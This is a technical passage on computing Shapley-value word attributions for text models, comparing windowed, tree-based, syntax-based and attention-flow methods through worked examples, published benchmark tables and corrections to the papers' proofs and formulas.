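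How narrow the intervals need to be depends on the question. Suppose ten repetitions of 500 runs give "dull" a score of 0.31, "plot" 0.12 and "but" 0.08, and that every interval extends 0.05 on either side. These intervals are narrow enough to rank "dull" first. To decide whether "plot" ranks above "but", the analyst should calculate the difference between their scores in each repetition, because errors in scores from the same regression are related. If the interval for the difference is 0.04 plus or minus 0.06, it would have to shrink by more than a third to exclude zero, which would take more than 11,250 runs instead of the original 5,000. If that is too many, the analyst can report "plot" and "but" as tied.

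A learned predictor needs a different check because running it again gives the same answer. The analyst can set aside a few dozen texts, estimate their scores with thousands of model runs each, and report how well the predictor's rankings agree with those estimates. These texts should come from the same source as the ones the predictor will explain. Yang and colleagues' predictor, trained on Yelp, still reached a rank correlation of about 0.50 on film reviews, but they advise against relying on such transfers without verification.

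## Using word order, phrases and syntax to limit the coalitions

Most coalitions that KernelSHAP samples are word combinations that nobody would write. For example, "It not heartwarming" is one coalition from the film review "It is not heartwarming or entertaining. It just sucks." *L-Shapley and C-Shapley* (Chen, Song and colleagues, 2018) points out that such fragments are rare in real text and that a model trained on it may be unable to interpret them. Some methods therefore fix in advance which coalitions to run, based on phrases, grammar or the distance between words. This can take far fewer runs, but the result is usually no longer the Shapley value.

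A negation far from the word it negates is a good test of these methods. Suppose a classifier reads "I do not think this film is good". In this invented example, its log odds are 2 if "good" is present without "not", −2 if both are present, and 0 otherwise, regardless of which other words are present. The Shapley values are −2 for "not" and 0 for every other word, including "good". "Good" adds 2 by itself, but its half of the −4 interaction with "not" cancels this.

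### Nearby words: L-Shapley

L-Shapley (the L stands for "local") scores each word within a window. Let $N_k(i)$ be word $i$ and the words up to $k$ places to either side. The score is the ordinary Shapley value of $i$ in a game with only those players:

$$\hat\phi_i^{\,k}=\frac{1}{|N_k(i)|}\sum_{\substack{T\subseteq N_k(i)\\ i\in T}}\frac{v(T)-v(T\setminus\{i\})}{\binom{|N_k(i)|-1}{|T|-1}}.$$

Words outside the window are absent from every run. A text of $n$ words takes about $4^k n$ runs, where $k is the number of neighbours on each side of a word, because neighbouring windows share half of their coalitions. That is four runs per word for $k = 1$ and 1,024 for $k = 5$.

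In "not very good" with $k=1$, the window for "good" contains only "very" and "good", so "good" scores 2.5. "Not" scores −1, because its window doesn't include "good". The longer sentence has the same problem for any $k$ below 5, where "good" scores 2 and "not" scores 0. "Good" then looks like the only word that mattered, even though the prediction is negative.

### Connected spans: C-Shapley

C-Shapley ("connected") uses only unbroken spans of text. It approximates what "not" adds to "It … heartwarming" by what "not" adds to "heartwarming" alone. If $C_k(i)$ is the set of spans that contain word $i$ and lie within its window, the score is

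$$\tilde\phi_i^{\,k}=\sum_{U\in C_k(i)}\frac{2}{(|U|+2)(|U|+1)|U|}\left[v(U)-v(U\setminus\{i\})\right].$$

The fraction is the probability that, if the words arrive in a random order, the rest of $U$ is already present when $i$ arrives and the two words bordering $U$ are not. The number of runs is proportional to $k^2n$, so wide windows need far fewer runs than with L-Shapley.

The published weight is correct only for a span with a word on each side. A span of $u$ words at the edge of the text borders only one word, so its weight should be $1/(u(u+1))$, and the weight for the whole text should be $1/u$. Without this correction, a word that always adds 1 would score close to 1 in the middle of a long text with a wide window, but at most 1/2 at the beginning or end. The same correction applies at the edges of a window.

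Removing a word from the middle of a span leaves two pieces, so the formula still requires the model's output on a text with a gap. Chen and colleagues avoid this by assuming that the value of such a text is the sum of the values of its pieces. With that assumption and an unlimited window, C-Shapley equals the *Myerson value*, which Roger Myerson proposed in 1977 for games in which only connected players can cooperate.

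The assumption shifts credit to the words in between. When "very" is removed from "not very good", "not" and "good" are valued separately at −1 and 2, which add up to 1, although the model's output for "not good" is −2. Inserting "very" therefore seems to lower the log odds by 4, and "very" scores −1.17 instead of −0.17. In the longer sentence, "not" and "good" interact only when every word between them is present, so all six words from "not" to "good" share the −4 interaction equally. "Think", "this", "film" and "is" each score −0.67, the same as "not", and "good" scores 1.33.

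### When a window is good enough

Chen and colleagues prove a limit on the error under conditions about how words depend on one another. They measure dependence with the *absolute mutual information*,

$$I_a(X;Z)=E\left|\log\frac{P(X,Z)}{P(X)P(Z)}\right|,$$

which is zero only when $X$ and $Z$ are independent. Let $X_i$ be the word to score, $X_U$ any selection of nearby words, $X_V$ any selection of distant ones, and $Y$ the label that the model predicts. If

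$$I_a(X_i;X_V\mid X_U)\le\varepsilon\quad\text{and}\quad I_a(X_i;X_V\mid X_U,Y)\le\varepsilon,$$

then the expected difference between L-Shapley and the Shapley value is at most $4\varepsilon$. For C-Shapley the limit is $6\varepsilon$, and words beyond the border of each span must also meet the conditions.

Once the nearby words are known, distant words must add almost no information about word $i$, even when the label is also known. Distant negation breaks this requirement. If a negative review starts with "I do not think", a later adjective is more likely to be favourable than in other negative reviews, however far it is from the negation.

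The theorem also bounds only the average error over many texts, so the error on one text can be much larger. It applies to a conditional game, whose value function is the expected log probability of the label given the remaining words, but the experiments replace the removed words with padding and so use baseline games.

In those experiments, Chen and colleagues gave every method four model runs per word, which let L-Shapley consider one neighbour on each side. For C-Shapley, they fitted a regression to all spans of up to four words instead of using the formula. They masked the top-scored words in 1,000 test texts per dataset and measured how far the log odds of the predicted class fell. On film reviews with a simple convolutional network, which detects short word patterns, L-Shapley did best by a small margin. On news articles with a character-level convolutional network, L-Shapley and C-Shapley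 both beat KernelSHAP, LIME and permutation sampling. On Yahoo questions and answers with an LSTM, a network that processes text in sequence, C-Shapley did best by a large margin and L-Shapley did poorly. Chen and colleagues suggest that the LSTM responds to phrases longer than L-Shapley's three-word window.

None of these models was a transformer. Attention connects any two words in a single layer, so a transformer could rely on distant words even more than the LSTM. Four runs per word is also a small number for KernelSHAP, whose rankings on BERT are very unstable at that level. The results support using windows and spans to find important words with little computation when a model mostly responds to short phrases.

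### A tree over the text: Partition SHAP

Partition SHAP, the SHAP library's default for text, doesn't exclude distant words. Its ever smaller blocks of text form a *tree*, and it passes credit down this tree:

1. Run the model on the empty text and the full text. The difference is the credit to divide.
2. Split the text into two blocks and run the model on each block alone.
3. Give each block the average of what it adds when the other block is absent and when it is present.
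4. Split each block in the same way, once with the neighbouring block absent and once with it present, and average the results.
5. Repeat until the blocks are single tokens.

When "very good" is treated as a block in "not very good", the first split gives −3.5 to "not" and 0.5 to the block, the same scores as when the phrase was a single player. The second split divides the block's score between its words. Without "not", the block adds 3, of which "very" gets 0.5 and "good" gets 2.5. With "not", the block subtracts 2, so "very" gets −0.5 and "good" gets −1.5. Averaging the two cases gives 0 for "very" and 0.5 for "good".

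These are *Owen values*, which average over only the orderings in which the members of each group arrive consecutively. If "very" and "good" form a group, four of the six orderings of "not very good" qualify; in the other two, "not" arrives between them. Fulop (2024), in *Levels Structures for Feature Attribution in Explainable AI*, notes that Owen's 1977 definition has only one layer of groups, and that the version with nested groups is properly called the *Winter value*. SHAP's documentation uses "Owen values" for both.

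The tree has a limited effect on the scores. Whatever the tree, each word in a pair comes before the other in half of the permitted orderings, so each gets half of a two-word interaction. For "I do not think this film is good", a completed Partition SHAP calculation gives −2 for "not" and 0 for "good", the same as the Shapley values, even if the tree puts the two words in different halves.

The tree affects only how credit is divided for interactions among three or more words. "Not very good" has one such interaction, worth −2, and the Shapley value gives each word a third of it. If the tree groups "very good", "not" gets half and the other two words get a quarter each. If it groups "not very" instead, "good" gets half, which lowers its score from 0.5 to 0. The distortion can be larger in longer phrases. If an effect of "would not watch again" requires all four words and the tree separates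 "would" from the other three, "would" gets half of the effect instead of a quarter.

An analyst can supply a different tree, as Menzio and colleagues did to keep financial terms together. For images, *ShapBPT* (2026) builds each tree from the image's contents because its developers consider SHAP's fixed hierarchies too inflexible. HEDGE, an earlier method for text, splits the text where neighbouring phrases interact weakly.

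### The cost of a tree, and what happens when the budget runs out

SHAP's documentation promises an exact answer in quadratic time, but only for a balanced tree, in which each split divides a block in half. The number of blocks doubles at every level, and so does the number of contexts in which the software must split each one. Every split takes two runs. For $n$ tokens, where $n$ is a power of 2, the total is

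$$2+\tfrac23(n^2-1).$$

That is 172 runs for 16 tokens and 684 for 32. SHAP's *Exact explainer* tutorial gives the same quadratic growth for Owen values on a balanced tree. But a tree that splits off one token at a time takes $2^n$ runs, as many as an exact Shapley calculation.

In a published copy of SHAP's *_partition.py*, the default budget is 500 runs, so a balanced calculation starts stopping early at a text length somewhere between 16 and 32 tokens. The software splits the blocks with the largest effects first. When the budget runs out, it divides each unsplit block's credit equally among the block's tokens.

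Suppose the budget for the longer sentence covers only the first split, between "I do not think" and "this film is good". The first block's credit of −2 is divided equally among its four words, so each scores −0.5 and "I" seems to matter as much as "not". The second block scores 0. The rule for choosing the next split can also hide important words. If "brilliant" adds 3 and "boring" subtracts 3, a block that contains both has no net effect and is split last. If the budget runs out before then, both words score 0.

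SHAP's *Partition explainer* tutorial defends this behaviour for text and images, where giving credit to a continuous stretch makes sense, but advises against it for tabular data. The behaviour may have affected Menzio and colleagues' scores for the sentence about the dollar. Ordinary SHAP gives "between" and "the" identical values to nine decimal places, and does the same for "United" and "States". Unsplit blocks would produce this pattern, so the large drop in the score for "differentials" after the team changed the grouping may come partly from the budget.

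The code also has a faster setting, `fixed_context`, that examines each block in only one context and takes $2n$ runs in total for any tree. If that context always includes the rest of the text, this amounts to leave-one-out, with any discrepancy in the total distributed through the tree. For "not very good", it gives −4.33, 1.17 and 0.17. These values add up to the correct total, but "very" now appears to support the positive label more than "good" does.

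Fulop compared complete tree-based scores with exact Shapley values on a house-price model with eight features and found them close for most examples. He also tested a model that Slack and colleagues had designed to deceive explanation methods. The model used only race to make predictions about criminal defendants, but behaved differently on the artificial inputs that KernelSHAP creates. Partition SHAP revealed the dependence on race, which KernelSHAP did not reveal, but also gave large scores to some irrelevant features. Restricting coalitions can therefore make the inputs more natural, but both tests used tabular data.

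### Dependency trees: SyntaxShap

A tree can also come from grammar. In a *dependency tree*, each word attaches to the word it modifies or completes, and the main verb is usually at the top. *SyntaxShap* (Amara, Sevastjanova and El-Assady, 2024) uses the levels of this tree to explain a language model's next-token predictions. The paper calls this the first SHAP-based method to include syntax, although Mosca and colleagues' review had already listed GrammarSHAP, which builds hierarchical explanations from a sentence's grammatical structure.

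SyntaxShap allows a coalition if it contains every word above some level of the tree, any selection of words from that level, and nothing below it. To score word $i$ at level $l$, it takes the set $A_i$ of allowed coalitions that reach no lower than level $l$ and don't contain $i$, and calculates a plain average:

$$\phi_i=\frac{1}{|A_i|}\sum_{S\in A_i}\left[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\right].$$

A weighted version, SyntaxShap-W, multiplies the result by $1/l$ so that words near the top count for more.

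If 15 words fill five levels of three words each, this approach needs 270 marginal contributions, compared with 245,760 for exact Shapley values. For $L$ equal levels, the number grows in proportion to $nL2^{n/L}$. Real sentences are less regular, and a level with 12 words would alone have 4,095 coalitions.

A word's score does not depend on the words below it. In "not very good", "good" is at the top, so its score is its effect on an empty text, which is 2. "Not" scores −3.67 and "very" scores 0. For the longer sentence, a parser might put "think" at the top, "not" and "is" on the second level, and "good" on the third. "Not" would score 0 because no coalition used to score it contains "good". "Good" would also score 0 because it adds 2 in half of its coalitions and subtracts 2 in the other half. Every word in the sentence would score 0, although the full text lowers the log odds by 2.

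Other parsers treat "good" as the head of its clause and place it on the same level as "not". The scores are then −1.78 for "not" and 0.22 for "good". Both conventions are grammatically reasonable, and the classifier is the same in each case.

Amara and colleagues tested their method on GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, a larger decoder, using English sentences of at most 15 tokens with the last token removed. They kept the top-scored half of the words, blocked attention to the rest, and added up the resulting drops in probability for the model's ten likeliest next tokens. Lower is better:

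| Method | Mistral, negation pairs | Mistral, general facts | Mistral, stories | GPT-2, negation pairs | GPT-2, general facts | GPT-2, stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.574 | 0.711 | 0.657 | 0.501 | 0.572 | 0.578 |
| Leave-one-out | 0.594 | 0.760 | 0.705 | 0.239 | 0.257 | 0.253 |
| Permutation sampling | 0.684 | 0.786 | 0.723 | 0.251 | 0.283 | 0.284 |
| Partition SHAP | 0.599 | 0.708 | 0.667 | 0.462 | 0.546 | 0.551 |
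| SyntaxShap | 0.499 | 0.638 | 0.612 | 0.273 | 0.350 | 0.357 |
| SyntaxShap-W | 0.449 | 0.674 | 0.637 | 0.259 | 0.429 | 0.414 |

SyntaxShap did better than the other methods on Mistral, but on GPT-2 it did worse than both leave-one-out and permutation sampling on all three datasets. Those two methods did very well on GPT-2 but, oddly, worse than random scores on Mistral. How Mistral responds to the removal of words may explain its results better than syntax does. The gap between permutation sampling and Partition SHAP on GPT-2 is also suspiciously large for two methods that treat all two-word interactions identically. Their code came from different libraries, which may have removed words differently.

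Amara and colleagues also looked at 22 sentences in which Mistral's prediction ignored a negation, such as "A father is not a father". SyntaxShap ranked the negation as the most important word in more than 80% of them. They conclude that faithful explanations needn't match human expectations. But the high scores could also be wrong, since the predictions seem to ignore the negation. Removing the negation and checking whether the prediction's probability changes would help to test this.

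### Which axioms survive

The table assumes that the window or tree is fixed before the analyst runs the model, and that C-Shapley uses the corrected weights.

| Method | Efficiency | Symmetry | Null player | Additivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L-Shapley | no | no | yes | yes |
| C-Shapley, running texts with gaps | no | no | yes | yes |
| C-Shapley, adding up separate pieces, unlimited window | yes | no | no | yes |
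| Partition SHAP, complete | yes | partly | yes | yes |
| Partition SHAP, out of budget | yes | no | no | no |
| SyntaxShap | no | within a level | yes | yes |

For "not very good", the output changes by −3, but the L-Shapley scores add up to 1.33 and the SyntaxShap scores to −1.67. SyntaxShap loses efficiency because it averages over a selection of coalitions that no longer corresponds to complete orderings. Amara and colleagues attribute the loss to the model's non-linearity, which means that adding a word can lower the output. That can't be the reason, since ordinary Shapley values add up correctly for this phrase even though several additions lower the output.

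Partition SHAP keeps a weaker form of symmetry. Interchangeable tokens in the same smallest block get equal scores, as do interchangeable blocks split from the same larger block. Tokens in different parts of the tree may get different scores even if the model treats them identically. Once the evaluation budget runs out, a token that never affects the model can get a share of its block's credit. Additivity also fails, because the model's outputs determine which blocks the software splits.

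For L-Shapley and SyntaxShap, an analyst can compare the sum of the scores with $v(N)-v(\varnothing)$, which takes at most two extra runs. A large gap means that the restriction has left out important interactions, but a small gap is weaker evidence that it hasn't, since errors can cancel. This check doesn't help with Partition SHAP, because its scores always have the right total. For that method, it is better to look at the credit left on unsplit blocks, which the code returns as `hierarchical_values`, then increase the number of model evaluations until little remains and repeat the calculation with a second tree. If a word's score changes sign between two complete trees, it depends on interactions among at least three words, and the block that contains them is a better unit to report than the word.

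## Using attention instead of repeated model runs

The methods described so far all run the model on many reduced versions of the text. A single run on the full text produces attention weights for every pair of tokens, so several teams have tried to get Shapley values from those weights instead. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky, whose paper started this line of work, claim that attention weights and leave-one-out scores can't be Shapley values, but that attention flow, a quantity derived from the weights, can. Whether each of these three claims holds depends on which game is used to define the scores.

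### Any list of scores fits some game

Suppose someone scores $n$ words by any method at all and gets $x_1,\dots,x_n$. Now define a game in which a coalition is worth the sum of its members' scores:

$$v(S)=\sum_{i\in S}x_i.$$

Any list of numbers $x_1, \dots, x_n$ gives the Shapley values of an *additive* game, in which a coalition's value is the sum of its members' numbers. Player $i$ adds $x_i$ in every ordering, so its Shapley value is $x_i$, and the scores satisfy all four axioms for this game. For example, the word lengths 3, 4 and 4 are the Shapley values of the words in "not very good" when a coalition's value is its number of letters. Being the Shapley values of some game is therefore no reason to prefer a set of scores.

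Ethayarajh and Jurafsky's first proposition nevertheless states that if one token gets more attention than another, there is no game for which attention weights are Shapley values. Their proof is easiest to follow with some invented weights from a single layer:

| Attention | to "not" | to "very" | to "good" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| from "not" | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 1 |
| from "very" | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 1 |
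| from "good" | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 1 |
| Total received | 1.2 | 0.4 | 1.4 | 3 |

1. A player has only one Shapley value, so a token's score must be all the attention it receives: 1.2, 0.4 or 1.4.
2. Shapley values are efficient, so the payoff must be the sum of the attention weights, which is 3 for the full text.
3. When a token is absent, the others redistribute their attention and their weights still sum to 1. A coalition of $s$ tokens therefore has a total of $s$, and each new token adds 1.
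4. Every Shapley value is then 1, which contradicts the scores in step 1.

Players that don't attend to anything, such as input embeddings, are a separate case. Each adds nothing to the total, so its Shapley value is 0, even though at least one of these players receives some attention.

The proof has a gap between steps 2 and 3. Efficiency fixes the value of the full text at 3 but not the value of any smaller coalition. Step 3 sets those values by letting the weights readjust. If the weights stay as they were in the full text, "not" and "good" together are worth 2.6, and the Shapley values are exactly 1.2, 0.4 and 1.4. The proposition is therefore false as stated. The proof shows only that attention totals are not the Shapley values of one particular payoff, the number of tokens in the coalition.

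### The argument about leave-one-out

Ethayarajh and Jurafsky's third proposition has a similar problem. A player arrives last in $1/n$ of the orderings, so its leave-one-out score, $\mathrm{LOO}_i$, contributes $\mathrm{LOO}_i/n$ to its Shapley value, and the other orderings contribute the rest. They argue that the two scores can't be equal if the rest isn't zero. Their condition is that the player changes the value of some coalition besides the one containing everyone else.

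That condition is too weak. The scores are equal whenever the rest equals $(n-1)/n$ times $\mathrm{LOO}_i$, which is true of every player in an additive game. In the letter-counting game, "very" always adds 4, so its leave-one-out score and its Shapley value are both 4.

The correct condition follows from the pieces $d(T)$ used to prove uniqueness. Leave-one-out gives a word the whole of every piece it belongs to, while the Shapley value gives it a share of $1/|T|$. The difference is

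$$\mathrm{LOO}_i-\phi_i=\sum_{T\ni i}\left(1-\frac1{|T|}\right)d(T).$$

For "not" in "not very good", the difference between the two scores comes from its interaction with "good", which is −3, and the interaction of all three words, which is −2. The leave-one-out score of −6 minus the Shapley value of −3.17 is $\tfrac12(-3)+\tfrac23(-2)=-2.83$. The two scores agree only if a word has no interactions or its interactions cancel in this sum. Words in a language model interact a great deal, so Ethayarajh and Jurafsky are right that leave-one-out scores usually differ from the Shapley values of the same game, even though their proof doesn't establish it.

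### How attention flow works

Abnar and Zuidema proposed *attention flow* in 2020. It treats the transformer as a network of pipes, with one node for each token at the input and after every layer. A pipe connects token $j$ in one layer to token $i$ in the next, and its capacity is the attention weight $a_{ij}$, averaged over the heads. A *maximum flow* algorithm sends as much as possible from the inputs to the outputs, such that no pipe exceeds its capacity and every node in between passes on exactly what it receives. An input token's score is the amount that flows out of it.

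An analyst can also include the residual connections, which carry each token's old vector past a layer, by halving all the attention weights and adding 0.5 to each token's weight on itself, as Abnar and Zuidema do. They also proposed *attention rollout*, which multiplies the attention matrices from successive layers instead of solving a flow problem.

Ethayarajh and Jurafsky's second proposition is that these flows are Shapley values if the players all come from one layer and the payoff is the total flow through the coalition. In their proof, the algorithm runs once, on the whole network. Blocking a token then reduces the total by that token's outflow and leaves the others' outflow unchanged. A token therefore contributes the same amount to every coalition it joins, and that amount is its Shapley value. The players can't come from different layers because the same unit of flow would count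 more than once.

This is the additive game again, because the algorithm runs only once and the payoff is the sum of the scores from that run. A more interesting payoff would be the maximum flow after blocking the tokens outside the coalition, which would require running the algorithm again for each one. But then the tokens would no longer contribute independently.

Metzger, Siber and colleagues (2022), in *Attention Flows for General Transformers*, give an example. A third token attends to each of two earlier tokens with weight 0.5, and the next layer attends to the third token with weight 0.5. Either of the first two can send 0.5 alone, but together they can't send more than 0.5 because they share the last pipe. The possible scores are:

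| Calculation | First token | Second token | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| One maximum flow | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Another maximum flow | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Shapley values, recalculating the flow for each coalition | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Separate maximum flow for each token | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

The first two rows are equally valid results of Ethayarajh and Jurafsky's method, although the two tokens have identical connections. Metzger and colleagues conclude that the method may violate symmetry. But the symmetry axiom guarantees little when the scores define the game. Each row satisfies it in the additive game made from its own scores, because the tokens are not interchangeable in that game.

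Ethayarajh and Jurafsky acknowledge that the total flow doesn't measure whether a prediction is correct, but they say it reflects the model's confidence. For a BERT classifier, the natural destination is the final node of the classification token. The total flow to that node is 1 for every text, so it can't reflect confidence. The flow can't be larger than 1 because the pipes into the destination have a total capacity of 1. A flow of exactly 1 can always be constructed by working backwards from the destination. If node $i$ has to pass on $r_i$, it can draw $r_i a_{ij}$ from each node $j$ in the layer below. The weights sum to 1, so it draws exactly $r_i$, and since $r_i$ is never more than 1, no pipe exceeds its capacity.

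Attention rollout assigns the same amounts to the input tokens. For this destination, rollout is one of the maximum flows, so its scores would be Shapley values under the second proposition. But Ethayarajh and Jurafsky say that rollout values cannot be Shapley values.

### Separate flows and decoders

Metzger and colleagues avoid the competition between tokens by running a separate maximum flow for each one, as in the last row of the table. A coalition's payoff is the sum of its members' separate flows. They call the correspondence with Shapley values trivial, since they have defined the payoff as a sum of independent contributions. Their scores are unique, because all maximum flows through a network carry the same total amount. However, running the flows separately counts shared pipes more than once, so the scores in the example add up to 1, twice what the two tokens can send together.

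The method also extends to decoders and encoder-decoder models. In a decoder, pipes lead only from a token to itself and to later positions, and the destination is the final node of the last token before the prediction. This structure favours some positions over others, so the method normalises the scores so that every token would score $c$ if every pipe had the same capacity $c$.

The published correction doesn't remove the advantage that earlier tokens have. When the model predicts token $n$ out of $O$ tokens, the correction divides the flow from token $m$ by $1+(O-(n-m))-m$, which simplifies to $O-n+1$. This doesn't depend on $m$, so it divides every token's flow by the same number. The divisor should be $n-m$, because if all edges have the same capacity $c$ and there are at least two layers, token $m$ can send $c$ along each of $n-m$ separate routes.

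Metzger and colleagues found that in GPT-2 and DialoGPT, a dialogue model, the first token contributed most to the flow whatever the input was. They suggest that DialoGPT may have learned this from short conversations on Reddit. If their software uses the published divisor, some of the effect could come from the calculation. The models may also attend heavily to the first token.

Another of their examples shows that attention flow can underrate a token that changes the prediction. A RoBERTa sentiment model gave "John is a good killer" an 89% probability of being negative and less than 1% of being positive. Adding a smiling emoji at the end changed these to 10% negative and 59% positive. Attention flow still ranked "killer" as the most important word and gave the emoji a low score. Some heads sent their full flow to the emoji, but averaging over the heads hid this.

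Metzger and colleagues recommend using the method to supplement other tools. The method's network leaves out the feed-forward part of each layer, which also affects the output.

### Making the maximum flow unique

Azarkhalili and Libbrecht (2025) show in *Generalized Attention Flow* that the ambiguity in the bottleneck example is common in practice. They built the same network twice, with the pipes running in opposite directions. The maximum total flow was the same in both, but the individual flows differed for every combination of text length and number of layers they tried.

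They conclude that Ethayarajh and Jurafsky's scores can't be Shapley values, because Shapley values are unique. This reasoning isn't quite right, because Shapley values are unique only for a given game, and each maximum flow defines a different game. The problem is that the payoff is undefined until the software returns an arbitrary one of these flows.

Their solution adds a penalty, the *log barrier*, that makes one flow better than all the others. If $F$ is the total flow, $f_e$ the flow in pipe $e$ and $u_e$ its capacity, the software minimises

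$$-F-\mu\sum_e\left[\log f_e+\log(u_e-f_e)\right],$$

where $\mu$ is a small positive number. The penalty grows without limit as a pipe becomes empty or full, so the flow spreads out over the available routes. The objective is strictly convex, which means that it has a single lowest point. As $\mu$ approaches zero, the total approaches the true maximum. The two tokens in the bottleneck example then get about 0.25 each.

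The complete method works as follows:

1. Run the model once and save the attention weights. For two of the three variants, also run a backward pass to find the gradient of the output with respect to each weight, which measures how much a small change in the weight would change the output.
2. Set the capacity of each pipe. The AF variant uses the attention weight, GF uses the gradient, and AGF uses the weight times the gradient. GF and AGF replace negative values with zero. All three then average over the heads.
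3. Add a source that feeds one end of the network and a target that collects the flow at the other.
4. Solve the penalised flow problem and score each input token by its outflow.

Azarkhalili and Libbrecht use the same argument as Ethayarajh and Jurafsky to prove that the results are Shapley values. The barrier makes the scores unique, but the game is still additive. Suppose the third token in the bottleneck example gives the second token a weight of only 0.2, and the rest of its attention goes to a token outside the game. Recalculating the flow for every coalition gives Shapley values of 0.4 and 0.1. A barrier on just these three pipes gives 0.375 and 0.125 as $\mu$ approaches zero. Both pairs add up to 0.5, but only the first reflects what the network could carry if a token were absent.

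The paper's printed Shapley formula is missing a factor of $1/n$. It weights each marginal contribution by $\binom{n-1}{|S|}^{-1}$, so anyone who implements it as printed will get scores that are $n$ times too large. For "not very good", the scores would sum to −9 instead of −3. The proof in the appendix uses the correct weights, so the mistake doesn't affect the result.

### Games made from attention weights

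Eggen and colleagues try to choose a proxy game that resembles the model. They start from a linear approximation. If $g$ is the model's logit for a class, then the contribution of the attention weights in one head is roughly

$$\sum_{i,j}a_{ij}\frac{\partial g}{\partial a_{ij}}.$$

As in Grad-SAM, an earlier method by Barkan and colleagues, they replace negative gradients with zero. They then average the products over all layers and heads to get one table $M$, where $M_{ij}$ measures how much token $i$'s attention to token $j$ supports the class. They build three games from this table.

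In the *classification token game*, a coalition's value is the sum of $M_{\mathrm{CLS},i}$ over its members, where CLS stands for the classification token. This game is additive, so the standard Shapley formula just returns $M_{\mathrm{CLS},i}$ for token $i$, and the calculation adds nothing. Eggen and colleagues call the result a scaled version of the original numbers, but the standard formula leaves them unscaled.

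In the *mutual game*, a coalition's value is the sum of $M_{ij}+M_{ji}$ over all pairs of its members. A single token is worth $M_{ii}$. The appendix of their paper derives a closed formula, which simplifies to

$$\phi_i=\frac12\sum_{j\neq i}(M_{ij}+M_{ji})+\frac1n\left[M_{ii}-\frac1{n-1}\sum_{j\neq i}M_{jj}\right].$$

Each token's score is half of its exchange with every other token, plus a small correction that compares its attention to itself with the average for the others. Suppose the exchanges in "not very good" are 0.1 between "not" and "very", 0.6 between "not" and "good", and 0.3 between "very" and "good", and each word's attention to itself is 0.1, 0.1 and 0.4, respectively. The scores are then 0.30 for "not", 0.15 for "very" and 0.55 for "good", which sum to 1, the value of the full coalition.

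The *maximum game* counts only the larger of $M_{ij}$ and $M_{ji}$ for each pair. This maximum is a fixed number that doesn't depend on the rest of the coalition, so replacing $M_{ij}+M_{ji}$ with $\max(M_{ij},M_{ji})$ in the formula above gives the exact Shapley values. Eggen and colleagues instead list every coalition for short sentences and sample 100 coalitions for longer texts, because they say the formula can't be simplified when the maximum is non-linear.

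The avoidable sampling error was large. On long film reviews, random sampling gave a comprehensiveness of 0.060 for this game, compared with 0.119 for sampling with KernelSHAP's weights. All three games have closed formulas and need only one forward and one backward pass through the model.

Sun, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Shapley Values Calculation for Transformer Explainability*, simplify the model instead of replacing its payoff. Their work concerns heatmaps for images, but the idea applies to any transformer layer. They separate the attention weights from the rest of the computation and freeze the other values that would normally change, so the layer's output becomes a linear function. The players are the amounts of attention paid to each token. With $m_j$ equal to 1 if the attention to token $j$ is present and 0 otherwise, the attention step for token $i$ takes the form

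$$\sum_j m_j a_{ij}u_j.$$

With the attention weights frozen, each token contributes $a_{ij}u_j$ regardless of which others are present, so there is no need to try different coalitions. But in the real model, the weights on the remaining tokens increase when a token is removed, and frozen weights can't do this. Freezing also ignores that "not" can change how other tokens attend to "good", which is how a transformer can handle negation.

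### How well the scores find important words

The two text papers test their scores by masking the top-scored tokens. Azarkhalili and Libbrecht mask 10% to 90% of the tokens in BERT classifiers and report the average AOPC. SST-2 contains sentences from film reviews, and IMDb contains full reviews.

| Method | SST-2 | IMDb | Yelp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flow, attention times gradient (AGF) | 0.427 | 0.498 | 0.429 |
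| Flow, gradient only (GF) | 0.412 | 0.491 | 0.396 |
| Flow, attention only (AF) | 0.371 | 0.313 | 0.398 |
| Raw attention | 0.348 | 0.329 | 0.383 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.382 | 0.367 | 0.385 |
| AttCAT | 0.405 | 0.371 | 0.431 |
| PartialLRP | 0.371 | 0.323 | 0.443 |

AttCAT combines token vectors, gradients and attention, while PartialLRP passes credit backwards from the output. Of the 14 methods in the study, AGF scores highest on both SST-2 and IMDb. Plain attention flow scores lowest on IMDb, even below raw attention. In one example sentence from the study, it gives every word almost the same score. Making the flow unique is therefore not enough to produce a good ranking, and most of the improvement comes from the gradients.

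PartialLRP and AttCAT beat AGF on Yelp. Azarkhalili and Libbrecht blame slang and typing errors in the reviews, but they don't test this, and AGF leads on Amazon reviews, which probably contain plenty of both. The ranking also depends on the measure. When they measured the classifier's F1 score after masking, where lower is better, KernelSHAP slightly outperformed AGF on SST-2 (0.53 against 0.54), although AGF was far ahead on IMDb (0.46 against 0.67).

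Flow didn't save much time either. For a ten-word sentence, AGF took 2.31 seconds and KernelSHAP 2.34, while raw attention took 0.12. The optimisation also gets harder with longer text, because the number of connections between layers rises with the square of the number of tokens. A 12-layer model with 512 tokens has about 3.1 million connections.

Eggen and colleagues also tested BERT classifiers, but they masked at most half of the tokens and averaged the results differently, so their numbers aren't comparable with those above.

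| Method | Comprehensiveness, SST-2 | Comprehensiveness, IMDb | Sufficiency, SST-2 | Sufficiency, IMDb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classification token game, with gradients | 0.227 | 0.236 | 0.153 | 0.208 |
| Mutual game, with gradients | 0.166 | 0.125 | 0.178 | 0.213 |
| Grad-SAM | 0.152 | 0.115 | 0.191 | 0.229 |
| SHAP | 0.219 | 0.178 | 0.149 | 0.179 |
| Raw attention from the classification token | 0.134 | 0.133 | 0.221 | 0.237 |
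| Random scores | 0.070 | 0.039 | 0.279 | 0.302 |

On SST-2, the first method and SHAP are too close to separate, given the reported uncertainty. On IMDb, the first method is clearly better on comprehensiveness, and SHAP is clearly better on sufficiency. Matching SHAP this closely with two passes through the model is a good result. But the best method's Shapley values are identical to its inputs, so its performance comes from gradient-weighted attention, not from the Shapley value. The mutual game, where the Shapley calculation does change the scores, is only slightly better than Grad-SAM.

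It is less clear how these scores compare with exact Shapley values of the model's own predictions, which Eggen and colleagues could calculate only for SST-2 sentences of up to 15 tokens. The exact values have a comprehensiveness of 0.301 in one version of their paper and 0.215 in another. The classification token game scores 0.209 in both versions, which is about 31% below the first figure and about 3% below the second.

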